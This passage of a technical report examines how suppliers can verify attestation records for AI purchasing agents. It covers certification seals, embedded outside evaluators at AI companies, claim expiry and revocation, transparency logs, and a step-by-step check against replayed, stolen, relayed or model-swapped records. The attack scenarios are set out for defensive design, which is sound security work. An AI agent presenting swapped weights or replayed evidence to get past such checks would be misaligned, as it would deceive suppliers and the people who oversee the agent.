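For AI agents, the experiment is most relevant to claims that a second auditor can check independently, such as a test score or the share of large orders with an approval. A trade association could collect fees from every manufacturer that uses purchasing agents, assign the auditors and repeat a fifth of their tests. But conditions in Gujarat were unusually favourable. The regulator could order plants to take part and punish them for high readings, whereas a bearings supplier can only refuse an order. It is also easier to repeat a pollution reading two weeks later than to repeat a test of an agent, whose model and tools may have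 changed by then.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied a market in which the companies seeking approval paid the certifier. Websites could display a seal from TRUSTe to reassure visitors about privacy. A seal is useful evidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones:

*P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)*

Edelman tested this on about half a million popular sites, using automated checks for spam, spyware and other harmful behaviour.

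| Sites | Total | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, as did 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. Edelman found the same pattern after accounting for sites' popularity and type. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Sites with BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, but the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant.

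TRUSTe (2006) replied to early results that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures describe its procedure and are not evidence about the comparison between sites. A better objection is that Edelman measured things TRUSTe didn't certify. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still follow TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the company that supplied the data.

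The study shows a correlation among websites, so it can't establish that paid certification would attract the worst AI operators. The risk is greatest for a general badge, such as "trusted agent", that operators can get by filling in a form. A record with specific claims gives the supplier more to test, and a fraudster can't pass a proper hardware check with a false weights digest just by paying a fee.

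### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Even an honest auditor needs access to more than the finished model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses risks from the developer's own earlier use of it. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An outsider can't observe those procedures from the model alone.

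Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so Anthropic lets evaluators study it and publish their conclusions instead of making it all public. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require certain redactions.

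OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

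| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff that OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected evaluations |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
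| What the assessor may always disclose | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

In its first results under the new access, METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's own account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

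However, the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto a review. They reported no redactions, but their only source was Anthropic's internal report. An evaluator with more access can learn more, but also sees more that the company will want to keep private.

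The assessment also shows how a company's own statement can be accurate and still leave out something important. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

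OpenAI's terms are tighter. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than what he promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. He likens Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

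Under one of Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If Apollo relies on OpenAI's attestation, the published fact is still OpenAI's own assertion, although it appears in an outsider's report. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace, which removes the most obvious financial pressure. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, OpenAI chose the assessor, whereas assignment was random in Gujarat, and OpenAI also decides whether to grant more access.

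All these assessments concern models and practices inside AI companies. The bearings supplier could use one as evidence about a model provider, or about a particular model if the report identifies the version. The supplier would learn nothing from it about the manufacturer's tools, spending limits or approvals.

### Cost, delay and small firms

A common objection to independent attestation is that it is slow, expensive and easier for large firms to afford. If an audit costs 6,000 euros a year, it adds 6 euros to each order for a manufacturer that places 1,000 orders and 600 euros for one that places ten. Suppliers that insisted on audits could shut out small buyers whose agents work well.

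The web seals give this objection some support. BBBOnLine's website listed only 631 certificates for its stricter privacy seal, which had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones. BBBOnLine's other seal had about 50,000 members and much lighter checks, and Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy. The privacy seal cost up to $7,000 a year, compared with up to $7,999 for TRUSTe's, so the main difficulty seems to have been the time needed to examine each applicant rather than the price.

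The supplier can reserve independent attestation for cases where it matters. It can accept the manufacturer's word for a contact address and perhaps for everything on a 200-euro order. For larger orders, it can rely on records that other parties already keep. A second, outside log need not take much code or storage. Dai and colleagues built theirs from about 230 lines of standard code, plus a short set of rules for each log format. In the test with rules fixed in advance, it needed only 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked, although their own set-up used more.

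Zhao and colleagues also answer the complaint that approvals would slow every action. A person can approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single grant, and the auditor can still check each email against that grant. The researchers think this may be safer than requiring approval for every action, because people who face constant requests may start accepting them automatically. The second log needs to keep only the details that the decision rule uses, which limits how much private information it collects.

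Auditors can save more by sampling, as the Gujarat agency did when it repeated one measurement in five. Firms can also share the cost of an audit. If an auditor tests quill-2-purchasing once and signs a result that includes the digest of the model's weights, every customer that runs those weights can cite the result. Each customer still needs its own evidence about its prompt, tools and approval rules.

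Independent attestation may help small firms that deserve trust but lack a reputation. A supplier might accept an order from a famous manufacturer on its name alone, but an unknown manufacturer has no way except independent attestation to show that its agent follows sensible rules. Small firms benefit only if they can find an auditor. Few people can examine advanced AI systems, and one group that can, METR, is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

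## Freshness, expiry and revocation

Even an honest, independent auditor's finding, such as the October one about order approvals in the example record, can become outdated. The supplier therefore needs to know how old each claim is and whether anything has happened since that should invalidate the record.

### Four times

Every claim has four times that matter: when someone observed the fact, when the issuer signed the record, when the agent presented it, and when it expires. Suppose the agent presents the example record with its order at 10:15 on 1 December. The manufacturer signed the record at 08:00, and it expires at 20:00.

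| Claim | Observed | Age at 10:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of the weights and policy file | 1 December, 07:52 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Who may stop or alter the agent | 1 December, 08:00 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| A named person approves large orders | 16 October, 15:00 | Almost 46 days |
| Parent model | 14 September, 10:30 | 78 days |

If the manufacturer signs a new record the next morning, the issue time moves forward by a day, but the audit date stays the same. A supplier that checked only the issue time could keep accepting the October audit for years.

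The issue time in an Entity Attestation Token, defined in the IETF's *RFC 9711*, shows when the attester collected the claims and signed the token. The data behind a claim may be days older, such as a measurement taken when the machine started. In that case, the data has its own timestamp. *RFC 9334* makes the signer responsible for checking that stored values are still fresh when it signs them.

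Web certificates have the same problem. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, and may reuse that check when it issues later certificates. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum age of a reused check from 398 days to 10, and the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47, by March 2029. With both cuts in place, a certificate on its last day can depend on a check made at most 57 days earlier, down from 796.

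The supplier should also compare the record's expiry with the time of each order, not just with the time it first read the record. If the agent opens a connection at 10:15 and sends another order over it at 21:00, the record has expired by then.

### Timestamps, nonces and epochs

A fraudster may replay a genuine record or report after it has stopped being true. RFC 9334 describes three ways to detect this.

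| Method | Replay it stops | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Signed timestamp | Anything older than the reader's age limit | Trustworthy clocks that roughly agree |
| Nonce | Anything signed before the reader's challenge | An extra exchange of messages, and a memory of the nonces sent |
| Epoch identifier | Anything from a period that has ended | A trusted distributor that regularly sends everyone a new identifier |

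Timestamps are the simplest method, because the supplier can read them without contacting anyone. But many TEEs have no trustworthy clock and have to get the time from the host. A dishonest host could set the clock forward by a day and collect reports that will still look new tomorrow. The age limit also has to allow for differences between clocks. If the limit is five minutes and the clocks may differ by 30 seconds, a fraudster may have up to five and a half minutes to replay a report.

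A nonce removes the need for matching clocks, and it exposed the replayed report in Sokolov's experiment. However, it proves only that the signature is newer than the challenge. The measurement under the signature could be from last week. To limit the age of the measurement as well, the verifier can check that

*(t_now − t_nonce) + (t_signed − t_observed) < limit*

The verifier uses its own clock to measure the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer, and the attester uses its clock to measure the time between measuring the weights and signing, so the two clocks need not be synchronized. If the answer arrives 2 seconds after the challenge and the attester reports that it measured the weights 8,000 seconds before signing, the measurement is at most 8,002 seconds old. The verifier has to trust the attester to report the 8,000 seconds correctly.

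Software can also defeat a nonce by reusing the result of an earlier check. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS Architecture Alignment* describes an option in the company's agent toolkit that prevents this. When a caller requires freshness, the toolkit ignores stored results, sends a separate 16-byte nonce and rejects any response that doesn't return the nonce signed by the agent.

Epoch identifiers suit large groups of agents because the verifier doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each one. A distributor sends out a new identifier every few minutes, say, and each attester includes the latest one in its evidence. The verifier accepts the current identifier and perhaps the previous one, since messages take time to arrive. But anyone who can delay the identifiers on their way to a verifier can make old evidence look current, even if an attacker has since taken over the agent. *Epoch Markers*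 (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2025), which was still an IETF draft in July 2026, defines a format for the identifiers.

The bearings supplier deals with one agent at a time, so it has little need for epochs. It can send a nonce to confirm that the holder of the subject's key is answering now, and use the timestamps to judge how old each claim is.

### How long a claim stays reliable

The right lifetime depends on how often the fact changes. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate *r*. Divide the time *t* since the observation into *n* short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − *rt/n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rt*). The chance that the claim is out of date is therefore

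*P(t) = 1 − exp(−rt)*

If the software firm edits the system prompt once every 14 days on average, *r* is 1/14 per day.

| Time since the observation | Chance that the claim is out of date |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.5% |
| 1 day | 6.9% |
| 7 days | 39% |
| 14 days | 63% |

The issuer can also choose an acceptable risk *p* and solve for the lifetime:

*t = −ln(1 − p) / r*

With a 5 per cent limit on the chance that a claim is out of date, a claim about the prompt could last 17 hours from the time of observation, and a claim about a fact that changes once a year on average could last almost 19 days from that time. If the manufacturer's approval rule also changes about once a year, the October audit has a 12 per cent chance of being out of date when the order arrives.

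The issuer has to estimate *r* from past changes, and a quiet period can make the estimate too low. If the prompt hasn't changed in 60 days, the true rate could still be as high as one change every 20 days. At that rate, 60 days would pass without a change about 5 per cent of the time.

The formula fails when changes follow a schedule. If the software firm installs updates every second Tuesday at 06:00, a claim about the prompt will probably stay true until then and probably be false a minute later. The issuer should set the record to expire at the next scheduled update, whether that is 13 days away or one hour. Changes can also come in clusters, as when a faulty update needs a correction the next day.

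A dishonest operator is a worse problem because it can wait until the agent has been measured and then change it. Averages also don't predict when sudden outside events will happen. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that separate sources confirm the conditions for a particular action, with a signed expiry time on each confirmation. A fact may still change between the check and the action, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends either very short expiry times for facts that can change abruptly or a new check immediately before the action.

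The stakes matter too. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, an individual draft, recommends maximum ages for an agent's trust score, a number that summarises its behaviour:

| What the agent wants to do | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Read information | 24 hours |
| Run a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Change something outside | 5 minutes |
| Delegate elevated authority | 1 minute |
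| Make a purchase | 30 seconds |

The draft doesn't derive these limits. For a fact that changes every 14 days on average, the chance of a change within 30 seconds is 0.0025 per cent, so a 30-second limit makes sense mainly for sudden events such as a break-in. The draft also advises issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make transactions at least every five minutes. If an issuer refreshed them exactly every five minutes, the scores would be too old for a purchase 90 per cent of the time.

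### Different lifetimes for different claims

A single expiry for the whole record has to be short enough for the claim that changes fastest, which makes it too short for the others. The lifetimes below would be reasonable for the purchasing agent.

| Claim | What makes it out of date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage: the parent model | Nothing, although someone may discover that it was false | No fixed end |
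| Lineage: the weights now running | A restart or an update | One run, up to a day |
| Control: who may stop or alter the agent | New staff, new contracts, a move to another host | Two to three weeks |
| Conditions: prompt, tools and policy file | Edits by the software firm or the manufacturer | 12 hours, or until the next planned update |
| Conditions: people really do approve large orders | Approvers get careless, or the rule changes | One month |

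A signed statement about the parent model of quill-2-purchasing doesn't expire, because the training has already happened. The supplier only has to check whether the provider has withdrawn the statement. Control of the agent changes more slowly than its software, but it can change on a known date, such as the end of a contract. A claim about who controls the agent should expire on that date. A contact listed by role, such as "purchasing duty manager", stays valid longer than a named person, because the address keeps working when the shift changes.

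Claims about conditions need the shortest lifetimes because several people can edit the conditions without telling each other. Claims about approval habits are an exception because an auditor can't examine those habits every 12 hours, even though they may change quickly.

The manufacturer could issue a separate record for each group. If it prefers a single record, it can renew that record twice a day without changing the observation times, and the supplier can set its own age limit for each claim. Under the limits in the table, the supplier would reject the October audit but could still use the rest of the record.

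### Withdrawing a record before it expires

If someone steals the agent's key at 10:30, the example record remains valid for another nine and a half hours. The issuer can revoke the record before then, but this helps only if the supplier learns of the revocation.

| Method | Delay | Privacy | If the service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list: the issuer signs a list of withdrawn records | Until the supplier's next download | The issuer sees the download but not which record prompted it | The supplier can use its last copy until that expires |
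| Status list: each record has a fixed position in a long string of bits | Until the supplier's next download | As above | As above |
| Online query: the supplier asks about one record | Seconds, or days if the service reuses old answers | The service learns who is checking which record | The supplier has to refuse the order or take a risk |
| Short-lived record without revocation | Until the record expires | Nobody learns anything, since the supplier asks nobody | The supplier is unaffected, but an agent that can't renew its record has to stop |

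The example record's status address points to position 4182 in status list 7, where a 0 could mean that the record is still valid and a 1 that the manufacturer has withdrawn it. The W3C's *Bitstring Status List* sets a minimum of 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes. If the issuer has revoked a handful of records, the list compresses to a few hundred bytes. The supplier downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which of its many records the supplier is checking.

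The manufacturer already knows about the order, so the supplier reveals little by asking it directly. Privacy matters more when an outside verifier or auditor runs the status service, because that party would learn from individual queries who is trading with whom.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a similar mechanism for JWTs, CWTs and SD-JWTs. It could supply the status address that RFC 9711 lacks. The IETF had approved the draft by November 2026 and was preparing it for publication.

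### What happened with web certificates

Browsers used to check a certificate's status by querying the certificate authority through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer came, a browser could reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail). ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by Chrome engineer Adam Langley, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often block the query until the guest logs in, and with hard-fail an attacker could make many websites unreachable by disabling one status service. When Google's OCSP service failed, browsers such as Edge, Safari and Firefox still connected, according to agwa.name's *Google OCSP is Down*.

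Soft-fail gave little protection, though. To misuse a stolen website certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then block the status query too. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) likens the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A successful query typically took about 300 milliseconds and revealed to the certificate authority which site the user was visiting.

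Chrome switched to receiving a short list of important revocations with its regular updates. An attacker then has to block the updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is harder than blocking one query during an attack. The list was incomplete because a full one would have been too large.

The industry has since moved towards shorter lifetimes. In August 2025, Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak, and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt also made 160-hour certificates available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and notes that a stolen key could otherwise remain useful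 for up to 90 days. The short certificates are optional because not every website has automated its renewals.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) says the maximum lifetime of all public web certificates will fall to 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029. No certificate authority or browser maker voted against the plan, though five authorities abstained. The CA/Browser Forum argued that a certificate describes one moment and becomes less reliable with time. It also observed that authorities don't always revoke certificates when they should, but software enforces expiry dates very reliably.

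The supplier's position differs from a browser's. A thief with the agent's key can send orders from anywhere and may have no control over the supplier's connection to the status service, so the supplier would often catch the thief by querying the service, even under soft-fail. ImperialViolet makes the same exception for signed programs that arrive by email. The supplier can also use hard-fail for large orders, since a delivery of bearings can usually wait an hour. Hard-fail matters if the manufacturer runs its own status service, because a dishonest manufacturer could switch it off.

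An attacker can replay a status answer too, by saving a favourable OCSP answer from before the revocation and presenting it until it expires, often for several days. If the agent supplies the status answer with its order, the supplier has to check the answer's age as well.

Short lifetimes protect against a break-in only if someone notices it and stops the renewals. Otherwise, if the manufacturer renews records automatically, an intruder who controls the agent's machine will receive a new record every 12 hours.

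### Events that should end a record

Some events make a record wrong or unsafe immediately. The issuer can revoke the record only if it hears about the event, so someone must be responsible for reporting each one.

| Event | Who must report it | What should end |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces or retrains the model | The software firm, or the provider of an online model | The record for that running copy |
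| Another company takes over the agent | The old operator | The record and the old operator's delegations |
| Someone adds or changes a tool | The software firm, or the company that runs a remote tool | The record, unless it already allows for the change |
| The agent's private key leaks | The manufacturer or the cloud host, whichever notices first | Every record that lists the key |
| The issuer's signing key leaks | The issuer, to whoever certified the key and to its relying parties | Every record signed with the key |
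| The agent causes a safety incident | The manufacturer, or a supplier that sees it happen | The record, at least until someone has found the cause |

The manufacturer signs the example record, so contracts should require the software firm and the cloud host to notify it by a deadline. Web certificate authorities must revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain cases, but that would be too slow for an agent that can place a 40,000-euro order every ten minutes. The supplier can block the agent's key in its own system and call the duty manager without waiting for anyone else.

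The manufacturer has a reason to delay reporting its own safety incident, since its agent can't buy anything without a record. It has less reason to delay if the record can be suspended instead of permanently revoked. The W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* supports both, so the manufacturer could pause the record during an investigation and restore it afterwards.

When a key leaks, the issuer should publish the earliest time the leak could have happened. If it discovers at 14:00 that someone may have copied the key at 09:00, the order from 10:15 should be checked again. After a planned key change, by contrast, scores signed with the old key stay valid under Hood's draft until they become too old or the issuer revokes the key. The draft still has no procedure for withdrawing an agent's verified status when its operator loses control of the internet domain behind it.

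### How a transparency log exposes false dates

An issuer can write any date into a record. Suppose the manufacturer disputes the bearings order on 5 December and produces a record dated 1 December that limits the agent to 20,000 euros. The signature is valid, because the manufacturer holds the key. A thief with the issuer's key could also backdate records to before the theft.

A transparency log can expose both. The issuer submits each record, or its digest, to a public register run by someone else. The log combines its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root together with the current time. It returns a receipt with the digests that the supplier needs to confirm that the record is in the log. The supplier also checks that the log's time is close to the record's issue time. The manufacturer's new record could not get a receipt dated earlier than 5 December, four days after the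 record's stated date.

The log should also include revocations. Otherwise, after a bad purchase, the manufacturer could claim that it had withdrawn the record before the agent placed the order.

Contradictory records are harder to spot, because someone has to look for them. The manufacturer might show the supplier a record that requires approval above 10,000 euros, and show its insurer a record for the same running copy and hours that sets the threshold at 50,000. If the log contains both records in full, anyone who searches for run-0417 can find the conflict. If it holds only digests, to protect the manufacturer's privacy, outsiders see two values that look unrelated. Adding the running copy's identifier and the period covered to each entry would at least reveal that the two records overlap, and the supplier could then ask to see the other one.

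These checks work only if suppliers refuse records without a receipt, since a dishonest issuer would otherwise keep false records out of the log. Hood proposes logging trust scores as a safeguard against a compromised issuer, but an attacker who compromises the issuer can log false scores too, so the real issuer has to monitor the log for entries it didn't make.

The log's operator could also cheat by showing the supplier one version of the register and the insurer another. To detect this, the supplier and insurer can compare the signed roots they received. If the roots are from different times, the operator must prove that the later tree contains all of the earlier one, unaltered. Independent witnesses can make the same comparison for everyone and sign the roots they have checked, so the supplier doesn't need to find the insurer.

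## How a relying party checks a record

At 10:15 on 1 December, the purchasing agent sends the supplier its order for 40,000 euros' worth of bearings, along with the example record. The supplier's ordering system should refuse the order unless the record gets through the following steps:

1. Decide which claims this order needs and how old each may be.
2. Send the agent a nonce.
3. Read the format's name and version, and reject the record if they are unknown.
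4. Verify the record's signature with a stored key for the issuer.
5. For each claim, confirm that the party vouching for it may vouch for that kind of fact.
6. Have the agent sign the nonce, the supplier's name and the order with the subject's key.
7. Check the record's expiry, the age of each claim, and whether the issuer has withdrawn the record.
8. Appraise the evidence, or obtain a verifier's result.
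9. Compare the claims with the list from step 1.
10. Look for fields that contradict each other.
11. Accept the order, limit it or refuse it.
12. Keep the record and the results, and set the time of the next check.

The list in step 1 has to come from the supplier, because software that checks only the claims it finds will never detect a missing one. The list should also be short. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) discusses relying parties that use attestation to extract information the other side would not otherwise disclose.

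Formats differ in how they handle unknown fields in step 3. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), an individual IETF draft, defines a small signed receipt that shows whether a gateway allowed or blocked a request to a model. It requires checkers to reject any receipt with an unknown top-level field. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) requires recipients to ignore claims they don't know, so new claims can be added without breaking older software. But an unknown field might limit a record to orders below 5,000 euros, and a supplier that ignored it could accept a larger order, so rejection is safer when money depends on the record.

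In step 4, the supplier must obtain the issuer's key separately from the record. Chueayen requires this because a fraudster can write a record, sign it with a new key and enclose that key, and the signature will be valid.

Step 5 also applies to verifiers. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) tells the relying party to discard any finding it doesn't accept from that verifier, and any the hardware could not support. For example, a TPM can't hide a program's memory from the host, so the supplier should discard any finding that a TPM did so.

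### The purchasing agent's record

| Step | What happens with the example record |
|---|---|
| 1. Required claims | Orders above 10,000 euros need an accepted model measured within a day, a contact who can stop the agent, and evidence from the past month that a named person approves such orders |
| 2. Nonce | The system sends 32 random bytes |
| 3. Format | The system knows `example-agent-record/1.0` |
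| 4. Signature | The signature is valid under the manufacturer's key, which the supplier stored when it opened the account |
| 5. Authority | The manufacturer may name its own duty manager. The system needs the verifier's word for the weights and the auditor's for the approvals |
| 6. Possession | The agent's answer is valid under the key in the record |
| 7. Times and status | The record is valid until 20:00 and the issuer hasn't withdrawn it. The measurement is 2 hours 23 minutes old. The audit is almost 46 days old, so the system discards the approval claim |
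| 8. Evidence | The verifier's result, E1, is genuine. It contains the agent's key and the same digest of the weights as the record |
| 9. Policy | The model is on the supplier's list and the scope covers machine parts, but nothing supports the approval claim any more |
| 10. Contradictions | The system finds none |
| 11. Decision | The system holds the order until a named person approves it |
| 12. Next check | The system saves everything and will repeat the procedure at the next order |

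The system limits the order instead of refusing it because only one claim failed, and approval of this order is better evidence than an audit of past ones. Other limits might be a cap on the order's value or the number of orders per day.

Voit and colleagues recommend telling a refused party the reasons. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns a system's appraisal policy could learn about its defences. The supplier could tell the agent that its approval evidence is too old, which an honest manufacturer can fix, without revealing the order value below which the supplier doesn't require that evidence.

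The saved file should include the nonce, the agent's signature, the status answer, and the version of the supplier's policy. The supplier may need them in a dispute months later, when the status list will have changed. The supplier should also keep any receipt from a transparency log, in case the issuer's key leaks later.

### Six altered records

The table shows what happens when someone tampers with the record or misuses it.

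| Altered record | What happened | Step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | A fraudster resends an order from 09:00, including the agent's signed answer | Step 6: the answer contains an old nonce |
| Stolen | A fraudster copies the record and signs an order with a different key | Step 6: the signature doesn't match the subject's key |
| Wrong issuer | The software firm signs a record that names its own help desk as the party who may stop the agent | Step 5: the supplier accepts the firm's word about software but not about who controls the agent |
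| Expired | The agent presents the record at 21:00 | Step 7: the record expired at 20:00 |
| Swapped model | The manufacturer restarts the agent with a cheaper model but leaves the old digest in the record | Step 8: the verifier's new result contains a different digest |
| Missing control claim | The manufacturer leaves out who may stop the agent | Step 9: the supplier's list requires a contact |

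If the thief also has the agent's private key, the stolen record passes step 6. Only a revocation, which the relying party checks for in step 7, can then stop it.

The supplier might also miss a swapped model. If the manufacturer swaps the model at 09:00 and presents the 07:52 measurement, the measurement still passes because it is genuine and recent enough. For a large order, the supplier can send a nonce and require a new measurement that includes it.

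In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain tested similar alterations to agents' certificates in their simulation. As in their other tests, the agent's model refused some of the requests by itself.

| Certificate | Stopped without the relevant check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| From an authority outside the group | 56% | 100% |
| From an authority in the group, but for an organisation that isn't its own | 75% | 100% |
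| Expired | 54% | 100% |

The simulation didn't test what happens when a thief has a certificate without its private key, because it creates and checks signatures in the same process. The claim that this attack would fail is therefore only an argument. The simulation also stores the expiry date outside the signed data, where an attacker could change it without invalidating the signature, so a real system would have to sign the date.

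The supplier can keep the six altered records as tests for its own software. Chueayen publishes a similar set of receipts, and a correct checker must accept the valid ones and reject the invalid ones.

### An honest record relayed for another machine

A nonce doesn't prevent a relay attack. Suppose a fraudster sets up a fake bearings shop and the purchasing agent contacts it. The fraudster then orders from the real supplier, for delivery to a rented warehouse. When the supplier sends a nonce, the fraudster forwards it to the agent as if it came from the fake shop. The agent signs it, and the fraudster sends the signed answer to the supplier. The record is genuine, the key is correct and the nonce is new, so all three checks pass.

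Step 6 prevents this because the agent signs more than the nonce:

*d = H(nonce || supplier's name || H(order))*

The agent is dealing with the fake shop, so it signs the fake shop's name and the order it placed there. The supplier computes *d* from its own name and the order it received, so its value differs from the agent's. The agent's software should take the name from the certificate of the site it is connected to, because the fraudster could put any name in a message.

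Another approach is to tie the evidence to the encrypted connection. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) proposes extending the protocols that encrypt most web traffic so that either side can present attestation through them. But Sardar's team found a weakness in such methods, so the supplier shouldn't rely on the connection alone. Signing the order protects only the order, so if the supplier sends back a confidential price list, it could encrypt the list with a second key listed in the record.

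The manufacturer could also attempt a relay by running the approved model in a TEE on one machine and a cheaper model on another, then asking the first machine for a report whenever a supplier wants one. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes. For the purchasing agent, this means the report must contain the agent's public key, the TEE must have created that key, and the measured program must sign only orders that its own model wrote. If the program signs any order it receives, the second machine can still get the cheaper model's orders signed.

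### Why "none" is not a pass

AR4SI, a draft by Voit and colleagues, gives verifiers a common scale for their results. A verifier can grade eight aspects of a system, including its hardware, its configuration and the programs in its memory. Each grade is a whole number from −128 to 127.

| Level | Standard values | Private values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 and −1 | None | The verifier makes no statement |
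| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | The verifier supports trust in this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

For programs in memory, a value of 2 means the system loaded only approved files, 33 means some files are unfamiliar, and 96 means some are known to be unacceptable. If several values apply, the verifier has to choose one from the worst level among them. A check that accepts every value below 32 would also accept −128, which is in the worst level of all.

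A 0 means that the verifier had too little evidence, a 1 that it couldn't interpret part of the evidence, and a −1 that it malfunctioned. An attacker might be able to cause any of these, for example by withholding evidence or sending something that crashes the verifier. If "none" counted as a pass, the attacker could pass without forging anything. Sokolov classes "none" as inconclusive. Under AR4SI's suggested procedure, every aspect that the relying party requires must be affirming, so a "none" for any of them blocks the order. A "none" doesn't matter for an aspect the supplier doesn't need, such as encrypted storage on a machine that stores no secrets.

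EAR, a draft by Fossati and colleagues, puts these grades into a signed token and adds an overall status. The status can't be better than the worst grade, but a verifier may leave some aspects ungraded. In one example, a protected workload called "CCA Realm" has the status "affirming", although the verifier graded only its identity. EAR explains that the verifier may not know which programs the workload should contain, and leaves the relying party to complete the appraisal. The purchasing agent would run in this kind of workload, so a supplier that read only the status could accept the agent when nobody had checked its program and weights.

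EAR also keeps the attester's claims apart from those the verifier added, so the supplier can see who is responsible for each. It has one nonce field for the result and another for the underlying evidence, which lets the supplier check that both are new.

Both drafts date from May 2026 and reached their stated expiry dates in November. AR4SI's security section is still a placeholder, and the software libraries listed in the EAR draft are in alpha or pre-alpha. A strict checker would reject the sample token at the end of the EAR draft. The token has a format identifier from 2023 instead of the required one from 2026, and it stores the status under `ear.status`, whereas the draft's sample policy reads `ear_status`.

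### Running a verifier or hiring one

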